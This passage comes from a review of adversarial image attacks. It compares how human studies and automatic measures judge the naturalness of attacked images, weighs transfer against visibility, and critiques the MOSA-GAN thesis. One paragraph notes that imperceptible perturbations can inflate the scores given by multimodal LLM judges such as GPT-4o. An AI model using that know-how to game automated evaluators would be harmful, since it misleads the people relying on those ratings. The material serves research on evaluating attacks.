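The automatic measures agree best with viewers who have the original, as expected of full-reference measures, and less well with viewers who judge naturalness instead. For attacks that add noise, agreement remains fairly strong in every setting, so PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are reasonable for ranking bounded attacks. MS-SSIM does worse than SSIM on noise, as expected, because it gives little weight to fine detail. Most of these attacks had the same budget, so L-infinity could hardly rank them, and its near-zero values don't mean that the budget is irrelevant.

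These correlations compare averages for whole attacks, and the measures agree much less with people about individual images. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference measures with people's ratings of each altered image, separately for each attack. TOPIQ agreed best overall and came first for four of the six attacks, but its correlation was above 0.3 for only one of them. The table also gives TOPIQ's average score and two results from a comparison of whole sets of images. The number of images for each attack depends on its success rate.

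| Attack (most natural to people first) | Images | TOPIQ, correlation per image | TOPIQ, average | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | about 240 | 0.10 | 0.359 | 1,865 | 17 |
| ACA | about 1,270 | 0.14 | 0.278 | 793 | 11 |
| SemAdv | about 420 | 0.46 | 0.458 | 1,329 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | about 1,340 | 0.27 | 0.391 | 696 | 21 |
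| cAdv | about 910 | −0.06 | 0.299 | 548 | 19 |
| NCF | about 2,730 | 0.13 | 0.346 | 147 | 31 |

Some of the disagreement on individual images comes from the human ratings. Each participant rated 50 randomly chosen altered images, so a typical DiffAttack or ACA image received only about two ratings, too few for a reliable average. The small number of ratings can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP's images received about ten each and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10. For cAdv and NCF, nearly all the ratings were close to −2, so there was little difference between images for a measure to match.

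The combined score is calculated by ranking the six attacks on each of eight measures, giving 5 points for first place down to 0 for last, and adding up the points. NCF scores highest by a wide margin, with 31 out of a possible 40, although people found its images the least natural. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on automatic scores alone.

The conclusion is sound, but unequal set sizes probably explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance, here computed from DINOv2's features, is biased upwards for small sets. NCF had about eleven times as many images as AdvPP, and the two attacks with the fewest images have the two worst distances. The combined score also includes recall and coverage. NCF does well on both, as expected, since it has an altered version of 92% of the photographs in the set. Its combined score may therefore largely reflect how often it succeeds.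 Scoring the same number of images from each attack would show how much of the reversal remains.

The average TOPIQ score doesn't have this bias, and it fits people's judgements somewhat better. Across the six attacks, its rank correlation with the average human rating is about 0.4, compared with about −0.55 for the combined score. Six attacks are too few to make either correlation very reliable. TOPIQ also gives almost the same average score to AdvPP, which people found the most natural, and NCF, which they found the least natural.

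### GPT-4o as a rater

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o could replace the human participants at a lower cost. They gave it the participants' guidelines and asked it to rate each image from −2 to +2. Rating 2,966 images costs about $4.90.

| Images | Average rating by people | Average rating by GPT-4o | Rated on the correct side by GPT-4o |
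|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o's ratings agree with people's on the four attacks it flags most often. They are much less reliable on ACA, and GPT-4o rates most AdvPP images as real although people on average lean towards "modified". Its ratings are therefore least reliable on the most natural attack, where a tester most needs them. It makes sense to use GPT-4o as a cheap first screen. If it flags most of an attack's images, a human study is probably not worth the money yet, but if it rates most of them as real, people still have to check.

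GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these misses are a poor guide to current models. Fazlija and colleagues published more than 34,000 ratings, which make it easy to calibrate a newer model before relying on it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) describes how imperceptible perturbations can inflate the scores that such models give, a risk that human raters don't share. An attack might therefore raise its own rating without looking any better to people.

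### What carries over to GAN attacks

None of SCOOTER's six attacks uses a GAN, so its ratings can't show how natural AdvGAN or GE-AdvGAN images look. The ratings also depend on the victim. An attack has to make larger changes to fool a classifier trained to resist small ones, so the same attack might look better against an ordinary ResNet-50. This may be one reason cAdv did so badly here after scoring 47.6% in its own pair test, although the two tests also asked different questions and prepared raters differently. Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on an attack that trains on several surrogates to improve transfer. That attack had a gap of 1.0 and also failed, but only 108 of its images had fooled the victim.

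The protocol carries over to other kinds of attack because the screening, the mix of real and altered images, and the equivalence test don't depend on how the images are made. For images made from noise, the only change needed is a check that people still see the intended class.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used human workers to check adversarial images made by altering either the noise inputs or the style inputs of StyleGAN. In 99.2% of cases, the majority vote of three workers matched the intended class. Workers also judged whether images were real or generated, with ordinary StyleGAN images as a control. They called 74.7% of the ordinary images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial ones and 70.8% of the style-based ones. With 2,400 images of each kind, the 0.4-point gap for noise-based images could easily be chance, while the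 3.9-point gap for style-based images is probably real (give or take 2.5 points). So the noise-based attack made little difference to how real StyleGAN's images looked. Testing whether they pass for photographs would require comparing the 74.3% with the rate for real photographs.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) shows why the comparison with untouched images matters. In its study, 72 people sat at the same monitor, saw each image for two seconds and rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34.5% of the images from the new attack, compared with 74.1% and 61.1% for two older attacks and 7.4% for the original images. The new attack did better than the older two, but its artefacts were still obvious to many participants.

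The number of judgements should depend on the margin. Suppose a tester wants to show that people identify the altered image in a pair at a rate within 5 percentage points of chance. If people are in fact guessing, the equivalence test needs about 1,100 independent choices to have a 90% chance of passing. A margin of 2 points would require about 6,800, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin.

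## How to weigh transfer against naturalness

An attack usually fools more classifiers when it changes the images more, so a high transfer rate means less if the images look unnatural. Whether better transfer requires less natural images depends on whether a study holds the pixel budget, the attack or the success rate fixed.

### At one pixel budget, the generators transfer well and look worst

Zhao and colleagues gave all 23 attacks a perturbation budget of 16/255 and scored the altered images on PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000, LPIPS and FID. Their baseline was PGD, which has no added technique to improve transfer. The table covers PGD, DI and the five generators, including LTP, which Zhao and colleagues call "GAPF". The success rate is an average over four undefended victim models (DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ViT). Any wrong label counts as a success, even for TTP, which is a targeted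 attack.

| Attack | Average success | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Colour difference | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 |
| GAP | 67.4% | 25.2 | 0.611 | 0.847 | 0.285 | 146 |
| BIA | 83.4% | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230 |
| TTP | 86.9% | 25.8 | 0.678 | 0.764 | 0.270 | 210 |
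| LTP | 92.7% | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215 |
| CDA | 94.6% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

All five generators score worse than PGD on all five measures, and so does almost every other attack. The full results allow 120 comparisons with PGD, and PGD loses only two of them. Both are SSIM scores for versions of RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate. (The colour differences are useful only for comparing attacks with one another. On the usual CIEDE2000 scale, changes this large would average several units.)

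The generators did poorly partly because they change pixels more, as PSNR shows. Under the same budget of 16, CDA typically changes each pixel value by 15.7 (a PSNR of 24.2 decibels), while PGD typically changes it by 10.

Transfer can improve with little loss of naturalness on most measures. DI's average success rate is 22 points higher than PGD's, and its PSNR, SSIM, colour difference and LPIPS are almost identical. Only its FID is clearly worse.

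Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthiness may be at odds with transferability, but the strength of the link depends on how stealthiness is measured. Across their 25 attacks, counting PGD and both versions of RFA, the rank correlation between the average success rate and a worse score is 0.72 for FID, 0.32 for PSNR and 0.16 for LPIPS. With only 25 attacks, the PSNR and LPIPS correlations could be due to chance. The link with FID may be partly circular, because FID is computed with Inception-v3, which is also one of the four victims. When CDA's budget rises from 8 to 16, its success rate on Inception-v3 rises from 34% to 98% and its FID from 76 to 1,099.

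Part of the generators' lead in transfer over other attacks may come from a difference in surrogate models. Zhao and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the surrogate for these results, but their list of settings gives ResNet-152 for the generators GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA.

#### The user study

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to judge image quality. They made 24 versions of each of ten photographs, one with PGD and one with each of the 23 attacks. They then formed every possible pair of versions of the same photograph, including each version with itself, for 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 in all. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples said which image in each pair had the higher visual quality, or that the two were similar. The generators' images ranked lowest in visual quality.

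This agrees with the automatic measures, and it matters more because the judgements come from people. But the students compared altered images with each other, never with an untouched photograph, so the study can rank the attacks but can't show how often people would notice any of them. It also used only ten photographs, and viewers who know what adversarial noise looks like may dislike patterns that others would overlook.

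Software can recognise the generators' images too. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 400 images per attack to identify which attack had produced an image. It was right for 60% of the test images, compared with about 4% for guessing, and made no mistakes on the generators' images. The generators' perturbations look much the same on every photograph, so someone with a few examples could train a detector.

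### Within one attack, wider transfer barely affects the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues compared images from the same attack, using the human ratings from their SCOOTER study. Every image had already fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They tested each one on four ordinary classifiers (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-L and DeiT-B) and called the number it fooled its transfer breadth. They then computed the rank correlation between transfer breadth and the image's average rating. A negative correlation means that images that fooled more classifiers tended to look less real.

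| Attack | Rated images | Fooled none of the four | Fooled all four | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 422 | 92.4% | 1.4% | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| cAdv | 893 | 63.9% | 5.2% | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 60.7% | 3.9% | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.02 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 42.4% | 17.2% | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.10 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 75.9% | 2.5% | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.07 |
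| ACA | 1,099 | 17.0% | 52.9% | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |

All six correlations are close to zero, and their signs differ. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that fooling several classifiers and fooling people are largely separate goals. That is roughly right for these attacks, but the data can't rule out a moderate link. For SemAdv, only about 32 images fooled any of the four classifiers, so the number of classifiers fooled hardly varied between images. Most images also had only a few ratings, and random error in the ratings pulls a correlation towards zero. If only 40% of the variation in DiffAttack's average ratings reflected real differences between images, its true correlation would be about −0.25 instead of the measured −0.16.

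Comparing the six attacks with one another doesn't show a clear trade-off between transfer and naturalness either. ACA transfers best by far, cutting the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%, yet it has the second-smallest gap between real and altered images. It redraws the whole picture, often in a slightly abstract way, instead of adding a pattern to it. None of the six is a GAN generator, so these results may not hold for CDA or LTP.

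### Why the two results don't contradict each other

Zhao and colleagues compare different attacks, while Fazlija and colleagues' correlations compare images from the same attack. Suppose attack A's images fool one classifier on average and have an average naturalness rating of −0.5, while attack B's fool three and have an average rating of −1.5. Suppose also that, within each attack, images that fool more classifiers look just as natural as those that fool fewer. The correlation within each attack is then zero, even though B's images transfer better and are rated one point lower on average.

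This could easily happen in practice. One attack alters all its images in the same kind of way, so differences in transfer between them may come mostly from the photographs. A dog that already looks a bit like a wolf is easy to mislabel, however clean the image is. Two attacks can differ in the alteration itself, for example in how much of the budget they use or whether they cover the picture in a repeated texture.

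After choosing a method, an attacker needs to know how much worse the images will look after raising the budget until they fool more classifiers. Neither comparison measures this, because it requires running the same attack on the same photographs at several budgets.

### Comparing attacks at matched distance or matched success

The next table gives invented results for two attacks at three budgets.

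| Budget | A: success | A: LPIPS | B: success | B: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.03 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.08 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.20 | 85% | 0.40 |

B has the higher success rate at every budget. But at an LPIPS of 0.20 the ranking reverses, with A succeeding on 80% of the images and B on 60%. A also does better when the success rates are matched, because it reaches 60% at an LPIPS of about 0.12, if its curve is roughly straight between the measured points, while B needs 0.20.

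Plotting success against LPIPS across all budgets gives a trade-off curve for each attack. One attack dominates another if it has the better LPIPS at every success rate both can reach. The curves are more informative than a single matched point because they can cross. The plot should also show where each curve ends, since in the example only B reaches 85% within the budgets tested.

Dai and colleagues drew such curves for several iterative attacks, with budgets from 2 to 32, partly as a reply to Zhao and colleagues. In their tests, PGD has an average success rate of 32% at a budget of 16. Stronger attacks reach 32% at much smaller budgets, and their images then score better than PGD's. The difference can be large: to reach about 50%, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22 and MDCSMEF only 6. Dai and colleagues conclude that PGD looks better in the earlier study only because every attack had the same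 budget. (Leaving out the surrogate, which PGD presumably fools nearly every time, would lower the 32% to about 22%.)

Dai and colleagues didn't test generators, but Zhao and colleagues also ran their attacks at a budget of 8, which allows a rough check. The middle four columns give success rates in per cent.

| Attack, budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
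| PGD, 16 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 28.1 | 0.175 |
| LTP, 8 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 49.2 | 22.9 | 30.8 | 0.095 |
| DI, 8 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 46.4 | 20.7 | 33.4 | 0.062 |
| CDA, 8 | 45.4 | 69.4 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| DI, 16 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 28.0 | 0.176 |
| CDA, 16 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 24.2 | 0.337 |

With half of PGD's budget, LTP fools all four victims more often, and its images are closer to the originals by both PSNR and LPIPS. PGD's better-looking images at an equal budget are therefore a poor argument against generators. LTP's FID is worse, at 147 against 34 for PGD, but as before, this may reflect the attack's success.

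Whether CDA or DI ranks higher depends on the budget. At a budget of 16, CDA has the higher success rate on every victim, though only slightly on the first two. At 8, DI has the higher rate on all four. A paper that tested only one budget could accurately report either attack as the better one, depending on which budget it used.

Dai and colleagues are right that a stronger attack needn't look worse than a weaker one. But raising a single attack's perturbation budget still makes its changes more visible. As LTP's success rate on ViT rises from 22.9% to 72.5%, its LPIPS rises from 0.095 to 0.250. An attacker who needs wide transfer to transformers can choose a better attack, but will still have to accept larger changes than one who only needs to fool DenseNet-121.

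#### Finding the smallest change for each image

Each point on a curve uses the same budget for every photograph, although some need much less than others. The tester can instead find the smallest budget at which each altered photograph fools the victim, and report how the share of fooled images grows with the size of the change. The result is the best the attack could achieve, since a real transfer attacker doesn't have the victim's predictions, which this search requires.

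GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that F. Liu, Zhang and Zhang published in 2023, uses other classifiers to estimate how much an image must change to fool the victim. As Fazlija and colleagues describe it, the attack optimizes each image against one group of classifiers and stops at the smallest perturbation budget that fools a held-out group. In their human study, its images had an average rating of −0.52, the same as those of AdvPP, the most natural of the six main attacks. But only 3.6% of the images fooled the adversarially trained victim. Changes large enough to fool the held-out classifiers were evidently too small to fool a victim trained to resist them. A method that minimises changes can therefore produce images that look natural but transfer badly if the held-out classifiers are easier to fool than the victim.

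#### Combined scores

A single number makes it easy to rank attacks, but someone has to decide how much each property counts. One simple score is

$$S = R - w \times \text{LPIPS},$$

where $R$ is the success rate as a fraction and $w$ is the weight on appearance. At a budget of 16 in the invented example, A scores $0.80 - 0.20w$ and B scores $0.85 - 0.40w$. B wins if $w$ is below 0.25, and A wins if it is above. Nothing in the data determines the right weight, and LPIPS has no natural scale that would suggest one. An author who reports a combined score should also report both parts, so that readers can apply their own weights.

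A more meaningful combination is the share of images that both fool the victim and pass as real with people. The two rates don't determine this share. If 60% of the images fool the victim and people accept 50% as real, anywhere from 10% to 50% could do both. If the two properties are unrelated within an attack, as they nearly are in Fazlija and colleagues' data, the share would be about 30%. It is better to measure the share directly, which takes little extra work once people have rated a random sample of all the altered images, including those that failed to fool the victim. The acceptance rate for untouched photographs is still needed as a baseline.

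### An attack that claims to improve both properties

Dai and colleagues also designed an attack that is meant to make images less noticeable without reducing transfer. Their method, ST, is an addition to existing iterative attacks. They noticed that such attacks push many pixel values all the way to the limit, which causes visible speckles and coloured edges. ST therefore adds a penalty on the largest change:

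$$\min_\delta \; -J(\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_\infty,$$

where $J$ is the surrogate's classification error, $\delta$ is the perturbation, which still has to stay within the budget, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this directly is awkward because the penalty depends on only the largest entry. ST splits the problem between the perturbation and a second set of numbers $v$, one per pixel value, which pushes back against large changes. (This is why Dai and colleagues call the method "primal-dual".) Each step works as follows:

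1. Compute the direction $u$ in which the original attack would move the perturbation.
2. Move the perturbation by $\alpha(u - v)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Add to $v$ a multiple of the new perturbation, plus an allowance for how much it has just moved.
4. If the absolute values in $v$ add up to more than $\lambda$, shrink them all by the same amount, stopping at zero. Small entries disappear, so the push is strongest where the perturbation has been largest.

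At a budget of 16, ST lowered MI-FGSM's LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, while the success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. For OPS, the strongest attack tested, LPIPS fell from 0.293 to 0.257 and the success rate fell from 96.1% to 95.7%. Across seven attacks, LPIPS fell by an average of 17%. The largest change usually still reaches the limit, but Dai and colleagues think fewer pixel values reach it, which would explain why the images score better.

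The curves are good evidence that ST does more than weaken the attack, which a smaller budget would also do. At matched success rates, ST with MI-FGSM scores better than plain MI-FGSM over the whole range of budgets. The same is true over most of the range for the four other attacks tested this way.

The size of the gain is less certain. Dai and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each attack to get the best image scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the results, which probably overstates ST's gains a little. The gains also shrink with a different surrogate. For PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS, LPIPS fell by an average of 12% with ResNet-50 and 7% with a ViT.

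Using the ViT surrogate, Dai and colleagues also compared ST with three attacks designed to be hard to notice. At a success rate of about 63%, OPS with ST had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 for CAME, 0.162 for TESSER (2025) and 0.320 for PS Attack. Most of this difference must come from OPS, because ST usually lowers LPIPS by far less than a factor of four. The comparison is therefore better evidence for starting with a strong attack and lowering its budget than for ST.

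All of this evidence comes from automatic measures. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and call studies with people the natural next step. When LPIPS falls from 0.293 to 0.257, it might be that no one can see the difference. ST also works by changing the steps of an iterative attack, so it can't simply be added to a trained generator, which produces its perturbation in one pass.

### Judging one published claim: MOSA-GAN

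Areia's (2025) master's thesis, *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, describes MOSA-GAN, a GAN meant to combine effective attacks with good images. The thesis reports a fooling rate of 89.63% over five classifiers, with LPIPS "as low as" 0.23 and FID "as low as" 0.25. The LPIPS and FID figures are best scores, and the abstract doesn't say that all three figures come from the same set of images, so these excellent-looking results on transfer and naturalness may not have been achieved together.

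#### What the generator learned

Areia used Imagewoof, a part of ImageNet with ten dog breeds and about 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs. He altered the photographs with four existing attacks: FGSM and three universal attacks, which add the same perturbation to every photograph. He used five strengths, from 0.01 to 0.20 of the pixel range, or about 3 to 51 on the 0 to 255 scale. The strongest is more than three times the usual limit of 16.

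MOSA-GAN has two discriminators. One compares the generator's images with real photographs, and the other is meant to make them pick up the traits of the attacked photographs. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the generator's losses on the two tasks, its training minimises

$$-\log(\eta - \ell_1) - \log(\eta - \ell_2),$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly above the larger loss. This puts most of the effort into whichever task is going worse. With losses of 1.0 and 0.5 and an $\eta$ of 1.1, for example, the push on the first loss is 1/0.1, or 10, and on the second 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Neither task directly rewards the generator for making one of the five test classifiers give a wrong label. The generator learns to imitate attacked images, in the hope that the imitations will have the same effect.

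#### Whether the fooling rate measures transfer

The five victims are AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet18 and ResNet152. Areia trained them on the same ten breeds, to an average accuracy of about 96%. He counted only photographs that the victim had labelled correctly before the attack, which is good practice.

Whether this is a transfer test depends on which classifier, if any, was used to make the four original attacks. FGSM, for example, needs a classifier's gradients, and the section that describes the attacks doesn't name the classifier. If it was ResNet18, ResNet18 isn't an unseen victim. Even if none of the five victims was used, the result would be evidence of transfer only among older convolutional networks, not to transformers. All five are convolutional networks from 2015 or earlier, and four of them come from two families.

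The number of classes is a more serious problem. With ten breeds, a classifier that guessed at random would be wrong about 90% of the time, so we would expect a fooling rate like the reported 89.63% if the images no longer contained any useful information about the breed. An effective attack could produce that rate, but so could a generator that blurs the dogs or redraws them badly.

This happened earlier in the thesis. Areia's first generator had fooling rates of 87% to 91% and an LPIPS of 0.53 to 0.66. He reports that its images were often unrecognisable, with little more than silhouettes and colours left. A classifier that can't name the breed in such an image hasn't been fooled, since a person couldn't name it either. MOSA-GAN's images have a much better LPIPS, but a milder version of the same problem could still contribute to its similar fooling rate. Telling a border terrier from an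 Australian terrier depends on details that a picture can lose while still clearly showing a dog.

The tests with defences don't settle this. Areia reports that defences reduced the fooling rate only slightly, and he planned to treat a small reduction as a sign of strong adversarial examples. But classifiers would still misclassify badly redrawn dogs after the defences, because removing a perturbation can't restore a breed the generator has erased.

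#### Why the FID of 0.25 is hard to believe

Areia defines FID in the usual way, from the deepest features of Inception-v3. MOSA-GAN's score of 0.25 is implausibly low by that definition. Two separate sets of 5,000 real dog photographs, compared with each other, would probably score worse because FID is biased on small samples.

Comparing the generated images with their own originals would remove much of this bias, but a score of 0.25 would still be unlikely. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, PGD scores 34 against the originals, and every attack that transfers better scores higher. Images that mislead five classifiers about 90% of the time are unlikely to leave the features a sixth extracts almost unchanged.

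The improvement over the first generator is also suspicious. LPIPS fell by a factor of two to three, but FID fell by a factor of about a thousand, from 251–275 to 0.25. The two FID figures are most likely on different scales. Features from an early Inception layer, for example, can give much smaller distances. It is best to ignore the 0.25 until someone recomputes the score with a known layer, sample size and reference set.

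The LPIPS of 0.23 is more believable, but it doesn't show that the images look natural. It falls between the scores Zhao and colleagues measured for PGD and LTP at a perturbation budget of 16, though the comparison is very rough because the data and image sizes differ. Areia treats scores from 0.10 to 0.30 as good similarity, but LPIPS has no universal threshold for that. His evaluation plan relies on automatic scores and visual inspection rather than a study with independent raters.

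#### The missing tests

A few additional tests would make the claim much easier to judge:

- Train the same generator on clean photographs only, and measure how often the five classifiers mislabel its output. If they are wrong 15% of the time, most of the 89.63% comes from the imitated attacks. If they are wrong 85% of the time, the generator is simply bad at drawing dog breeds.
- Ask people who know the breeds to label a random sample of the images, mixed with untouched photographs at the same resolution. Only images that they label correctly should count as adversarial examples.
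- Run a SCOOTER-style study with a second group of people.
- Compute the original attacks on a named classifier outside the five, and add transformers to the victims.
- Report the fooling rate, LPIPS and FID for each setting of the two discriminators' relative weights. MOSA-GAN lets the user adjust these weights, so the results would form a trade-off curve.
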